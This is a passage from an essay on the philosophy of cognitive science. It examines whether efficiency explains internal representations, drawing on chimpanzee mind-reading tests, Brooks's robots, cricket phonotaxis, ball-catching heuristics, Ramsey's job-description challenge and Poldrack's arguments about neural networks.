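With two inputs and two outputs, an intermediate state saves no links. The last row is the bicycle example, in which many perceptions lead to one response and the intermediate state adds a link. Schulz's comparison makes grouping appear to need fewer links because he compares the links from perceptions to responses with those from internal states to responses, and leaves out the links that produce the internal states. Grouping can still be worthwhile in such a case if the response often has to change, or if the perceptions come in combinations, as they do with the coalition.

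An intermediate variable also restricts what the animal can do. Twelve direct links can have 12 unrelated strengths. When all the effects pass through one variable, every sign must affect the four responses in the same proportions, differing only in strength. If the ape should wait when a rival is facing the food but call an ally when a rival is staying close, it needs a second variable. Two variables take 14 links, more than the original 12. With ten inputs and ten outputs, four variables reduce the number of links from 100 to 80, but five need all 100. So the number of links an animal could save depends on how many hidden causes lie behind what it perceives.

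### Whose economy?

A diagram with fewer links is simpler for the theorist, but the animal's wiring may still have more links. The psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl noticed this problem in 1948. They observed that the learning theorist Clark Hull treated "symbolic constructs, intervening variables, or hypothetical entities" as roughly equivalent, although a symbol in a theory need not correspond to anything in a rat.

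In *Black box inference*, Elliott Sober (1998) proposed an empirical procedure for testing a model that has intervening variables against one that has none. He applied it to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Simplicity alone had not settled that question, since researchers on both sides appealed to it. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) recounts that Michael Tomasello and Josep Call favoured mind-reading because it unifies many observations, while Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk rejected it because they could explain the same observations without crediting chimpanzees with beliefs about minds.

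Sober's procedure starts with the rival models' predictions. If researchers record only how often one stimulus leads to one response, they can't tell whether anything lies between the two. A chimpanzee that avoids a watched piece of food 80 per cent of the time could have a direct link of that strength, or a chain of two steps that each work about 89 per cent of the time. Recording two responses to the same stimulus gives more information. If both depend on a shared intermediate state, they should tend to occur together even when the stimulus stays the same. If each has its own link to the stimulus, then once the stimulus is fixed, knowing whether one response occurred shouldn't help predict the other. Statisticians then say that the stimulus screens off one response from the other.

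### The tunnel and the trapdoor

Sober built his test from two experiments that Melis, Call and Tomasello published in 2006, which Andrews describes in *Snipping or Editing?* (2016). In one, chimpanzees stealing food overwhelmingly chose an opaque tunnel over a transparent one. In the other, they overwhelmingly chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. Either result could come from a learned habit, so Sober proposed giving each chimpanzee both choices close together in time and looking for a correlation between them. A chimpanzee that thinks about whether the human competitor will notice it has one reason for both choices, unlike a chimpanzee with separate habits for sight and sound.

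An example with invented figures shows how the predictions differ. Suppose a mind-reading chimpanzee enters a state that amounts to "he might notice me" on 70 per cent of occasions. In that state it makes each of the two safe choices 90 per cent of the time, and when it is not in that state it picks at random. It will then choose the opaque tunnel 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 per cent of the time, and the quiet door equally often. A chimpanzee with two separate habits, one for each task, could also make each safe choice 78 per cent of the time.

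| | Shared internal state | Two separate habits |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the opaque tunnel | 78% | 78% |
| Chooses the quiet door | 78% | 78% |
| Makes both safe choices | 64% | 61% |
| Chooses the quiet door after the opaque tunnel | 82% | 78% |
| Chooses the quiet door after the transparent tunnel | 63% | 78% |

The two animals give identical results on each task alone, and only the pairing distinguishes them. The difference is so small that researchers would need about 200 pairs of trials for an 80% chance of detecting it.

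The test also depends on the internal state varying while the stimulus stays the same. If the chimpanzee entered the state on every trial, its two choices would be independent, just as they would be if they came from two separate habits. A lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence against an intermediate state. A positive correlation might also come from some other shared cause. A chimpanzee with only habits could do well on both tasks when alert and badly on both when sleepy.

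Andrews raises a different objection, about what the shared state represents. Group-living chimpanzees learn from experience that they get food when nobody detects them, whether they hide behind a rock or suppress a food call. They could group these cases under an idea of detection that has nothing to do with minds, in the way that litmus paper detects acid. A behaviour-reader with this idea would show the same correlation as a mind-reader, so on Andrews's account the test may be unable to tell them apart. It could still support the existence of some internal state that links sight and sound, which is all that an argument from saved links requires.

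In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck argued that Sober's approach does not answer Povinelli and Vonk's challenge. She proposed applying the statistics of model selection to the models that chimpanzees use to predict behaviour, rather than to theorists' models of chimpanzees. Statisticians penalize a model for each adjustable number it contains, because a model with many of them tends to overfit past data and predict new data badly. Under a common version of the penalty, the Akaike criterion, a model with 100 link strengths is preferred to one with 20 only if its fit (the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data) is more than 80 points higher. A chimpanzee that estimates 20 strengths from a limited number of encounters is likewise less prone to overfitting than one that estimates 100. This gives mind-reading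 models a possible adaptive benefit. But the benefit could explain why chimpanzees have such models only if they do have them, and a test like Sober's is still needed to show whether they do.

### Objections to Schulz

Schulz has no comparable test for reflexes and representations. He says that representation brings no new kinds of behaviour, so watching what an animal does will rarely show which it uses. Drayson adds that this makes it harder to show that representational decision making is an adaptation. Biologists often use a behaviour specific to a capacity, such as recognizing faces, to infer what the capacity evolved for, but decision making in general has no such behaviour. She also notes that Schulz does not discuss whether the trait is heritable, as natural selection requires.

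Her main complaint is that Schulz compares efficiency without saying how to measure it. One could subtract a system's effort from what it achieves, or divide what it achieves by its effort, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose reflexes bring an animal 10 units of food and use 2, while representations bring it 20 and use 8. Representations are better by subtraction (12 units against 8), but reflexes are better by division (a ratio of 5 against 2.5).

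Drayson also objects that Schulz describes the reflexive organism as if it stored a table of dispositions and considered the entries, which would take concentration and attention. The table is the theorist's description of what the organism does. A table could likewise pair every water level in a cistern with a valve position, but the cistern would not contain that table. Reflexes do use metabolic resources, because an animal has to grow and maintain the nerve connections. Drayson doubts that anyone yet knows how to compare these with the resources needed to store and manipulate representations. The link-counting argument is less vulnerable to this objection than the talk of stored dispositions, since links can be physical connections, but it then has to rely on measurements of nerve tissue and energy rather than on savings in attention.

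The evidence from the brain is weak too. Schulz points out that the developing brain prunes unnecessary connections as a child becomes more sophisticated. Drayson replies, citing Poldrack, that fewer connections or less activity need not mean greater efficiency. The energy saved has to outweigh any loss in speed or performance, and Schulz does not consider whether it does. She adds that his link between cognitive and neural efficiency rests on correlations. Saved energy also helps an animal only if the animal can use it well. Schulz suggests that an organism might use it to grow a larger body, but this is an advantage only where there is enough food to sustain that body.

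Bill Skaggs, commenting on one of Schulz's online summaries, suggested a counterexample. Plants, animals and even bacteria have circadian rhythms, in which the levels of certain molecules track the time of day. Skaggs regards this as perhaps the most primitive form of representation. He thinks it is useful because an internal rhythm is more reliable than light, which clouds and other disturbances can interrupt. The rhythm makes up for information that is hard to get from the surroundings, but it does not simplify the connections between stimulus and response.

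Schulz answered that it depends on how the rhythm works. If the organism uses light to form an internal state for day or night and then responds to that state, it is making representational decisions, as his account allows. If the rhythm functions like an internal clock, the organism is perceiving and reacting to its own internal state, which he counts as a reflex. This defends his definition, but in the first case it leaves Skaggs's question about the benefit unanswered. The rhythm stands in for a single input, light, and with one input an intermediate variable always adds a link, so selection can't have favoured it for saving links. Schulz allows that representation may have benefits besides efficiency, so the example limits his account without refuting it.

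The answer also depends on how broadly Schulz uses "perception". In *Foundations of the Investigation of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz counts a decision as representational if it depends on mental states downstream of perception, which he says lets him "sidestep questions about the nature of mental representation". But many cognitive scientists think that the early stages of vision already involve representations, as Drayson points out, and Schulz accepts that perceptual states may represent. If they do, his theory is about why some organisms added further states after perception. Those further states save the same number of links whether or not they can be wrong about anything.

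Justin Garson (2019), in *Review of Efficient cognition*, calls the book a novel and empirically informed treatment of why organisms do not rely only on direct mappings from perception to behaviour, a problem he says philosophers have neglected. He also summarises the book and critically assesses its proposal.

Efficiency can also be an argument against representation. Schulz (2018), in *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, considers the argument that natural selection should favour decisions without representations, because representations use resources and an animal can often rely on its environment instead. He replies that this ignores the benefits of representation, and that an animal can also use its environment to reduce the resources representation needs, by storing intermediate steps outside its head or dividing a problem among several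 individuals. Drayson thinks this reply addresses the wrong opponent. It concerns tools and surroundings that supplement internal representations, whereas other theorists say that the body can replace them, as when the placement of a cricket's ears guides her to a chirping mate.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison would have to count every link, including those that produce the internal state, measure time, energy and mistakes in one unit, such as food or offspring, and account for how often circumstances change. Suppose that joining coalitions stops being worthwhile after a change in the group, and that an ape loses one unit of food with every wrong choice. An ape with 100 separate links makes 100 mistakes before it has unlearned them all, while an ape with a grouped state makes one. If each of the second ape's decisions also uses a twentieth of a unit more food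 because it takes longer, the 99 units it saved are gone after 1,980 decisions. With ten offers a day, the grouped state is better if the group changes every month (300 decisions), and separate links are better if the group changes once a year (3,650).

The result also depends on whether the grouped ape is compared with a table or with a rule that needs fewer numbers. A third ape could give one point to each of the ten cues for an attractive coalition and each of the ten cues for an offer, and join when the total reaches two. This works as long as it sees only one coalition and one offer at a time. It needs 20 links and a threshold, 21 numbers in all, the same as the ape with two internal states. If joining stopped being worthwhile, the ape would only have to raise the threshold. Schulz might call this rule a representation of what to do if the ape consulted it explicitly, but one nerve cell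 could apply it without any state for "attractive coalition" or "offer".

Internal states gain an advantage over the adding rule when several behaviours use them. Suppose the same two facts bear on ten decisions, such as whom to groom, when to share food and whether to stay close. The adding rule needs 20 links for each decision, or 200 in total. The ape with two internal states needs 20 links into them and two from them to each decision, or 40 in total. Researchers would therefore have to establish how many behaviours share the internal states to find out whether efficiency favoured them. Sober's paired tasks test this on the smallest possible scale.

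## Can behaviour be efficient without internal representations?

The ape with the adding rule needed no state for "attractive coalition", but it still had to sense and process all 20 cues every time. An animal can save more effort by leaving information in the world until it needs it, and by having sensors and a body that discard most of the input before it reaches the brain. For example, a cook who leaves the recipe open on the counter has no reason to memorize it. Many anti-representationalists think animals save effort mainly in these ways, rather than by building internal representations.

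### Robots that keep looking

Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT in the 1980s, partly in reaction to Shakey, a late-1960s robot. Shakey's computer turned camera images into a symbolic description of the robot's surroundings, planned movements from that description, and carried them out. Brooks pointed out that this worked only because engineers had prepared the rooms, which were carefully lit and bare except for large painted blocks. In an ordinary office, the description would be much longer, and somebody might move a chair before the robot had finished describing the room.

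Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of 12 sonar sensors that measured the distance to the nearest object in each direction. If each sensor could give ten different readings, there would be 10^12 possible combinations. Allen's lowest layer of control treated every object as pushing the robot away, more strongly the closer it was, and added up the pushes. A second layer chose a random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third steered towards distant open places. Allen did not need a map to avoid people and furniture, because its sensors kept supplying new readings.

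Adding the pushes together reduces 12 distances to two numbers, the direction and strength of the total push. Allen stored little besides its current heading and a running estimate of how far it had travelled. Brooks reported that it did better on comparable tasks, with much less computation, than the Cart, an earlier robot that relied on an internal model. But Allen only had to move around without hitting things, whereas Shakey could push a block to another room on command.

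Engineers working on self-driving vehicles for the US Defense Department had a similar experience in the 1980s. Their first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but failed because they could not recover accurate models from camera images. Two teams then wrote programs that found the region of the image that was road and steered to stay on it, and these worked.

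Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, observed that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose messages varied with features of the environment. If that is enough for representation, Brooks accepted representations too. Allen's total push is a compressed summary, since many arrangements of furniture produce the same total. A sceptic can reply, as with the steering fly, that the total is just a command to move. Brooks's position was less extreme than his reputation suggests. He rejected complete, symbolic models of the world, but a historical study, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as allowing "representations which are partial models of the world".

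### A cricket that hears one song

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards his song. Her ears are on her front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them, so sound reaches each eardrum both directly and through the tube from the other side of her body. The two sounds press on opposite faces of the eardrum, so they cancel if they rise and fall together and reinforce each other if one rises while the other falls.

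In a simplified cricket, sound takes a quarter of a cycle to cross from one ear to the other, either around the body or through the tube. If a male sings on the left, the sound reaches the outside of the left eardrum directly. It reaches the inside half a cycle later, after crossing to the right ear and coming back through the tube. Because they push on opposite sides, the two sounds reinforce each other and the eardrum vibrates strongly. At the right eardrum, both sounds arrive a quarter of a cycle late, so they cancel. For a song an octave higher, each crossing takes half a cycle and the sounds cancel at both ears, so the simplified cricket would be deaf to that song without having analysed it.

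On each side, a nerve cell fires once the eardrum has vibrated enough, and the cricket turns towards the side that fires first. The biologist and roboticist Barbara Webb proposed that these cells also explain why females prefer songs with a certain rhythm. If the pulses come too fast, the cells cannot recover between them, and if they come too slowly, the cricket rarely gets a signal to turn. In the 1990s she built a wheeled robot with two microphones and a circuit that imitated the cricket's connected ears, and the robot drove to a loudspeaker playing the song.

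The cricket steers using one variable, which side responded first. Nothing in this process lasts longer than the fraction of a second that its nerve cells take to recover. The philosopher Facchin explains in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that much of the song selection results from the shape of the cricket's body.

The signal is also a compressed summary, because a vast range of sounds leads to "left" or "right". It correlates with the presence of a male on that side, and a loudspeaker can trigger it when there is no male. The greenhouse controller's response to a hairdryer was perhaps a mistake only for the people who installed it, but a cricket that walks to a loudspeaker itself loses a chance to mate. This makes the case for representation stronger than it was for the greenhouse controller, although the signal does nothing except steer the cricket.

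### Catching a ball without predicting its path

To work out where a high ball will land, a fielder would need to know its speed, direction, angle of climb and spin, as well as the wind and air resistance. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a way to catch the ball without knowing any of these. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose the ball starts with forward and upward speeds of 20 metres a second each, and gravity reduces its upward speed by 10 metres a second every second. Without air resistance, it lands 80 metres away after four seconds. The table gives the tangent for three fielders standing still in line with the ball's path.

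| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | Rise of the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres (ball will go over) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Speeds up |
| 80 metres (right place) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Steady |
| 90 metres (ball will fall short) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Slows down |

A fielder who runs so that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate will meet the ball, whatever path it takes. The fielder should run back if the rise is speeding up and forward if it is slowing down. The tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. When the ball comes down to eye level, the height is zero, so the tangent can still be positive only if the distance is zero too. The rule therefore works in a wind, and the fielder doesn't have to know anything about gravity.

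In the 1990s Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders and found that they ran at speeds that kept the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rising at a nearly steady rate. The fielders were usually still running when they reached the ball, whereas people who had calculated the landing place could have gone there and waited. But fielders can follow this rule only while they can see the ball, and experienced players sometimes turn their backs on it, run, and then look up again. While they are looking away, they must be relying on information they have kept.

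The rule uses one variable, the change in the rate at which the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises. The fielder's movement removes the need to know where the ball will land. But before the rule can apply, the visual system has to pick the ball out from the crowd and the sky. The fielder also has to remember the angle from a moment ago to tell whether the tangent is rising faster.

| | Signal that controls the movement | What discards the rest | What is stored |
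|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | Direction and strength of the total push | The choice of sensors, and an addition | Heading and distance travelled |
| Cricket | The side that responds first | The ears and the tube between them | Traces lasting a fraction of a second |
| Fielder | Whether the rise is speeding up or slowing down | The visual system and the fielder's own running | The angle a moment ago |

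All three systems use compressed summaries, so they are consistent with the claim that a short summary is enough for good behaviour. They count against the further step to internal representations, because the summaries are brief and serve a single behaviour. The fielder's signal shows only whether the ball will land in front of or behind a fielder who stands still, not where it will land.

### Information in the light

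These examples owe much to the American psychologist James Gibson, who argued from the 1950s to the 1970s that perception is direct. A ball ten centimetres across and five metres away makes an image of the same size in the eye as a ball twice as wide and ten metres away. Many theorists conclude that the image contains too little information to guide action, and that the brain must supplement it with stored knowledge. Gibson replied that animals perceive through changes in the pattern of light at the eye as they move, rather than through single images. These changes depend lawfully on the animal's surroundings, and in his view the animal can pick up what it needs from them without inferring it.

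The psychologist David Lee worked out an example in 1976. An object of width s at distance d, approaching at speed v, takes up an angle of about s/d at the eye. That angle grows at the rate sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(s/d) ÷ (sv/d²) = d/v,

which is the time until the object arrives. A car two metres wide, 40 metres away and approaching at 20 metres a second takes up an angle of 0.05, which grows by 0.025 a second. A bicycle half as wide, half as far away and half as fast gives the same two numbers. Both will arrive in two seconds, so a pedestrian can step aside in time without knowing the size, distance or speed of either. Schulz's pedestrian needed one internal state for large, fast-approaching objects, and this ratio could supply it. The ratio is exact only if the speed stays constant.

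Gibson's followers have usually rejected representations. Golonka and Wilson belong to this tradition but think the rejection went too far (*Ecological Representations*, 2019). Light can't carry the mass of an object, only patterns of motion. But these patterns correspond one to one with properties such as mass, because the laws of physics make different causes produce different movements. An organism that responds to the pattern is therefore using it as a stand-in for a property it has no direct contact with. Golonka and Wilson borrow a definition from the computer scientist Allen Newell: X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as its input and its behaviour thereby depends on Y. Under this definition, both the pattern in the light and the nerve activity it causes designate the object.

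They cite recordings of infants' brain activity in tests with looming objects. Infants whose activity followed the looming pattern more closely did better at the task. On this account, the brain's job is to preserve the structure of the information, not to add to it. The account also explains how an internal state could come to be about something, because physical law connects the pattern with its cause. It allows for error too, if the organism relies on a pattern that doesn't correspond to the property it needs.

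But Newell's definition is very broad. Under it, the float in a cistern designates the water level, because the valve takes the float's height as its input and so behaves in a way that depends on the water level. Anyone who denies that a float is a representation will want a stricter test. Golonka and Wilson say that their analysis doesn't depend on the word "representation". Part of what they count as a representation is also in the light, outside the organism, so only the nerve activity could be an *internal* representation.

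Golonka and Wilson make a more useful distinction between controlling an action and selecting one. Control needs information that keeps changing with the world. Experienced drivers can't realistically mime steering without a car, and their mimed movements would often cause a crash on a real road. Selection needs much less information. A sign on a door that reads "Danger: Bear Inside" can make someone walk away even though they can't see the bear. Golonka and Wilson suggest that simple, well-practised patterns of nerve activity, such as those for familiar words, can recur when the original information is absent. These patterns can be used to select an action but not to control it. Allen, the cricket and the fielder are all examples of control.

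### Tasks the present cannot settle

Kirsh's reply to Brooks concentrated on how an agent selects its actions. He described Brooks's method as replacing representation with control, and thought it could achieve a lot. People doing a jigsaw puzzle don't need to plan ahead, because each piece either fits or doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. But a host making tea for guests has to match the cups, water and biscuits to the number of people, and stack the tray so that it survives the walk to the parlour. What the host can see in the kitchen isn't enough to work out how to do these things. Kirsh made the same point about taking precautions, predicting what other people will do, and following advice.

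Kirsh also argued from efficiency. To pick up an unfamiliar object, a robot has to suit its grip to the object's shape, weight, hardness and smoothness. A table that listed a grasp for every combination would be enormous, so he concluded that the robot should compute intermediate representations of these properties. As with Poldrack's argument, a table isn't the only alternative to representations. A soft rubber gripper that closes until it meets resistance adapts to many shapes without computing any of them, though it would still have trouble with an object that is much heavier at one end.

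Three years later, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio developed the first kind of argument into what is now called the representation-hungry challenge. They granted that robots like Brooks's worked without representations, but objected that the robots had faced only problems where a usable signal was present. Other problems involve targets that are absent, such as tomorrow's coffee, or abstract, such as the pope's belongings, whose signals have nothing obvious in common. Clark and Toribio argued that a general rejection of representations was premature because nobody had yet shown how to solve these problems without them, though they did not claim that representations were the only possible solution.

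Their main example concerns macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female can often count on her support in a fight, so other monkeys are wise to avoid fighting it, and they do so long after the grooming has ended.

An absent target poses a problem of missing information, which would remain even if an animal could store a response to every possible stimulus. Suppose a monkey had a lookup table with a response for everything it could possibly see, hear or smell at one moment. If two afternoons are identical to its senses, the table gives the same response on both, even if the monkey saw a rival groom the high-ranking female on the morning of the first. The monkey can respond differently only if it retains something from that morning, and a complete recording would work as well as a summary. The challenge therefore supports internal memory even for a creature with no need to compress.

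Abstract targets, such as the pope's belongings, are a mixed case because their appearance may not identify them. If the look of a robe or a ring always settled whether it was the pope's, an unlimited table could list every such object, and the only reason for a common internal state would be the saving in links that Schulz describes. But if a jeweller made an exact copy of the ring, the light reflected from it would not show who owned it, and information would be missing again.

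### Is the information really missing?

Facchin replies that the challenge wrongly assumes that when a target is absent, information about it is absent too. Other things in the environment may supply that information. Facchin's example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. She has no mental map of the city, but she gets there using station signs, metro maps, her phone and the help of strangers. Similarly, expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks so that they don't have to remember it, and some wasps leave a chemical mark on the places they have searched so that they don't have to recall each one.

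Facchin discusses robots that solve a T-shaped maze without any internal memory. In a typical maze, a signal near the start shows which way to turn at the junction, but it is gone by the time the robot gets there. A robot can solve the maze by moving towards the wall on the signalled side, then turning towards the nearer wall at the junction. Its position in the corridor stores one bit. Moving the robot to the middle would erase the bit, whereas an animal that remembered the signal could still turn correctly after being moved.

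Facchin also cites a simple network that distinguishes mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, although no single feature of the echo identifies either. The network has no middle layer, which is where researchers usually look for representations, so the echo itself must contain enough information. But the output is a weighted sum of 60 measurements, so it is a compressed summary of them. In the original experiments, Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski found that networks of this kind classified about 77 per cent of new echoes correctly. Adding a middle layer of 12 units raised this to about 85 per cent, so the extra internal states helped even though the information was already present.

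A second argument starts from two views that representationalists generally hold, that images are ambiguous and that signals from the moving body reach the brain too late to guide it. If so, perception and movement already involve abstract or absent targets, and the robots that Clark and Toribio accepted as free of representations have already met the challenge. The argument works against anyone who holds both views, but a representationalist could still answer that the robot Allen handles only a small part of what human vision and movement involve.

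Facchin's first argument shows that anti-representationalists can explain many more cases than Clark and Toribio allowed. It does not fully answer the challenge, because the anti-representationalists in question claim that *no* cognitive process needs representations. Facchin rejects only the assumption that environments are generally short of information, and accepts that some cases, such as dreaming, are different. A few such cases make a universal claim premature. Even Benedetta depends on something the environment does not supply. She has to keep track of where she wants to go, because the same signs would take another passenger to the football stadium. Facchin responds that questions about how she selects the right signs concern her internal mechanisms, not the availability of information. But her destination is also information, and the signs do not supply it.

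For the macaques, Facchin points out that monkeys that groom each other also tend to forage and sleep close together, and that dominant monkeys give signals so clear that even untrained people can recognize them. A monkey could therefore learn to associate a high-ranking female with the companions it often sees near her. Facchin adds that animal behaviour researchers prefer simple explanations like this unless they have evidence for something more complex, so the burden of proof is on the representationalist.

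This works well when the female is nearby, because her presence is a cue. It works less well when the groomer is alone, because the monkey must then rely on an association it learned from seeing the two together. So Facchin's explanation also requires something stored in the monkey, though it may be very simple. In a troop of 30, a tendency to avoid or not avoid each of the others takes 29 bits, and it need not include any record of grooming or rank. An anti-representationalist can regard it as a change in the monkey's dispositions, like the wear that makes a door stick.

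Researchers could test whether a monkey has more than a learned tendency to avoid the groomer by changing the female's rank. With only that tendency, the monkey would keep avoiding the groomer until a few encounters had taught it otherwise. If it stopped as soon as it saw the female lose her position, it would be combining what it had just seen with information it had retained about the grooming.

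## When does an efficient internal state count as a representation?

A monkey that stopped avoiding the groomer as soon as the high-ranking female lost her position would have to be storing something about the grooming. A sceptic could accept this and still ask why the stored thing should count as a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that anyone who says an internal state represents something must explain how it functions as a representation inside the system. He called this the job-description challenge.

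Ramsey separates this challenge from the question of what a state is about. Philosophers have proposed many theories of why a brain state is about cats and not dogs, but these theories assume that the state is about something. He thinks this assumption needs its own defence, and that many scientists never give one.

### Relays

Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents an edge if it fires reliably when an edge appears in a certain part of the visual field and its firing influences other cells. Ramsey replies that a state that responds to one thing and causes another is only a relay. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* recounts Ramsey's objection that the same reasoning would make a rifle's firing pin a representation, because the pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge.

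The beta-cell of the pancreas is a biological example. When blood sugar rises, the cell breaks down more sugar, which closes certain channels in its membrane. The cell's voltage then changes much as a nerve cell's does, and the cell releases insulin, which makes the muscles and liver take sugar out of the blood. The voltage is a compressed summary, because a huge number of blood states produce the same value. But Poldrack says that few philosophers would accept that beta-cells represent blood sugar in the way that brains represent the contents of thoughts.

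Ramsey worries that a loose standard would make it trivial to claim that minds contain representations. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives the example of the immune system, which responds reliably to infections without representing them. Ramsey makes a similar objection to Newell's definition of designation, which Golonka and Wilson borrowed. By that definition, a beer would designate Ramsey's dinner, because how his body digests the beer depends on what he has already eaten.

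Letting scientists define "representation" as they like can be misleading. *Representation Reconsidered* illustrates the problem with an imaginary "representational theory of diseases" that uses the word for viruses and bacteria. The theory would explain illness perfectly well, but calling the germs representations would add nothing to the explanation. Scientists who posit representations usually also expect the states to be capable of error and to explain mistaken behaviour. Renaming a relay a representation does not justify those expectations.

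Ward lists several philosophers who think Ramsey dismisses detectors too quickly. One of them, Robert Rupert, argues that a detector can be a genuine representation when it belongs to a cognitive system. Akagi proposes in *Representation Re-construed* that scientists attribute representations only to systems they regard as organisms. This excludes the rifle but would not, on its own, exclude the beta-cell, which is part of an organism.

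Ward extends the challenge from states that respond to the world to states that direct behaviour, such as commands and intentions. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract is a trigger in Ward's terms, and does not represent the instruction "contract". For Ward, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. An intention to get to work can lead to a bus ride or a walk, so it could meet this condition. The sum that steers the fly towards light always produces the same turn, so it would not count as a representation even if it were called an instruction.

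### Error, absence and use

Philosophers usually require a representation to be capable of error. The single-celled paramecium shows why this is hard to establish. When it bumps into something, even a large piece of food, its voltage changes and it swims backwards. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, explain that theories based on biological function count the response to food as an error, because the signal's function is to help the animal avoid threats. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that paramecia have representations, since they can only react in a fixed way to triggers. Deciding whether the paramecium has made a mistake requires a standard of correctness that the voltage alone does not supply.

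Another requirement is what philosophers call decouplability, which means that the state can do its job when its target is absent. A person can give directions to a house in another city without seeing the streets. The beta-cell's state normally lacks this property, because the pancreas does not simulate responses to past blood sugar levels.

In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, an internal state must bear some relation to the world that the system uses to perform a task. The relation may be a correlation, as between a cell's firing and the colour of a surface, or a match in structure, as between a map and a landscape. The system must achieve the task because a process such as evolution or learning has stabilized it. In Ramsey's version of one example, driftwood on an empty beach happens to lie in the pattern of the path to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until somebody uses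 it as a map.

Ramsey thinks some theories of cognition meet the challenge by positing internal maps or models, whose parts stand in for parts of the world. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* develops this idea and treats its conditions as sufficient but not necessary for being a representation. A system without an internal map could therefore still have other kinds of representations.

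These requirements are easy to satisfy if one reads them loosely, and the beta-cell then meets them all. Sulfonylureas, a common class of diabetes drugs, close the cell's channels directly, so it releases insulin even when blood sugar is low. One could say that the cell then misrepresents the blood sugar level, that it is working in the absence of high sugar, and that the body normally exploits the correlation between the cell's voltage and the sugar level. Shea applies the requirements more strictly, asking whether mentioning content explains the behaviour better than following the causes from input to output. For the rifle it does not, and the chain from sugar to channels to insulin seems equally complete without any mention of content.

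### Poldrack's case for brains and networks

Poldrack argues that representations are necessary, and also that the visual cortex and artificial image networks have them. For the second claim, he uses an early outline by Shea, which starts from a behaviour and a representational explanation of it, then asks why the explanation succeeds. The behaviour here is recognizing and naming an object. The explanation is that early areas of the visual cortex represent simple features such as edges, and later areas represent more complex ones. Poldrack holds that this explanation succeeds because the hierarchy matches a world in which objects are made of parts.

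Comparisons between artificial neural networks and monkeys suggest that the two process images through similar intermediate states. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues trained many networks to label photographs, without using any brain data, and picked the one that did best. They then recorded from monkeys looking at the same images. The network's early layers best predicted activity in early visual areas, and its later layers best predicted activity in later areas. Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images for particular neurons in the monkey's visual cortex, and these images made the neurons fire far more than any available natural image did. This similarity doesn't determine whether the states are representations, since two relays can resemble each other as closely as two maps.

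Poldrack's evidence for decouplability comes from experiments that stimulate the brain directly. When researchers used light to activate selected cells in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that was not there. Electrically stimulating face-sensitive areas in people has made them see illusory faces superimposed on what they were looking at. Activating cells in a mouse's hippocampus brought back a fear memory while the mouse was in a new place. Poldrack accepts that some will object because the cause comes from outside the brain, but he answers that the experiments satisfy a published definition, which requires only that a state sometimes perform its function without causal contact with its target.

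That definition is too weak to separate brains from relays, because a drug can drive a beta-cell in the same way, and a screwdriver can push a firing pin. The memory experiment is better evidence, since the cells store the effect of an earlier event and can use it elsewhere. A person remembering a face with closed eyes is a clearer case, because the brain produces the state on its own.

Poldrack's cases of error are adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network misclassifies them. In the best-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after such a change. Philosophers have long worried that cases like this might not be errors. If the network's state means "gibbon", the network is wrong, but if it means "gibbon or anything else that produces this state", the network can never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction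 problem.

Poldrack thinks the label is an error by the standard of the network's training objective, because engineers trained the network to minimize mistakes in classifying objects and the panda is not a gibbon. He attributes the error to the altered image landing in the region of the network's internal states that images of gibbons occupied during training.

This answers the disjunction problem for the label, but any classifier with a training objective can be wrong in this sense, even a network with no middle layers whose output is just a weighted sum of pixels. The objective also does not directly specify what units should respond to in the middle layers, where Poldrack locates the representations of ears and faces, so there is no stated standard for judging whether a "floppy ear" unit is mistaken. Brains pose a further problem because they evolved without an explicitly stated objective.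 Poldrack leaves open whether the approach extends to more abstract concepts.

### A choice for neuroscience

Anderson and Champion (2021), in *Some dilemmas for an account of neural representation*, reply that Poldrack correctly describes how neuroscientists use the word "representation", but fails to show that what they call representations are "representations in good standing". Neuroscientists apply the word to almost any systematic relation between brain activity and the world, while psychologists mean something closer to a thought about the world. Poldrack's argument covers a narrower class of states than neuroscientists call representations.

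Robins and De Brigard summarize the dilemma. A brain can match the world physically, as when neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring patches of skin, but an artificial network matches it only mathematically. If neural representation requires a physical match, the networks do not have it. If Poldrack drops that requirement, what remains is too minimal to serve as a mental representation.

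The force of the first half depends on what "physical" means. If it means a match in spatial layout, the requirement would also exclude much of the brain. Poldrack notes that hippocampal place cells fire when an animal is in particular locations, but that neighbouring cells need not respond to neighbouring locations. The second half doesn't depend on layout and is harder to answer.

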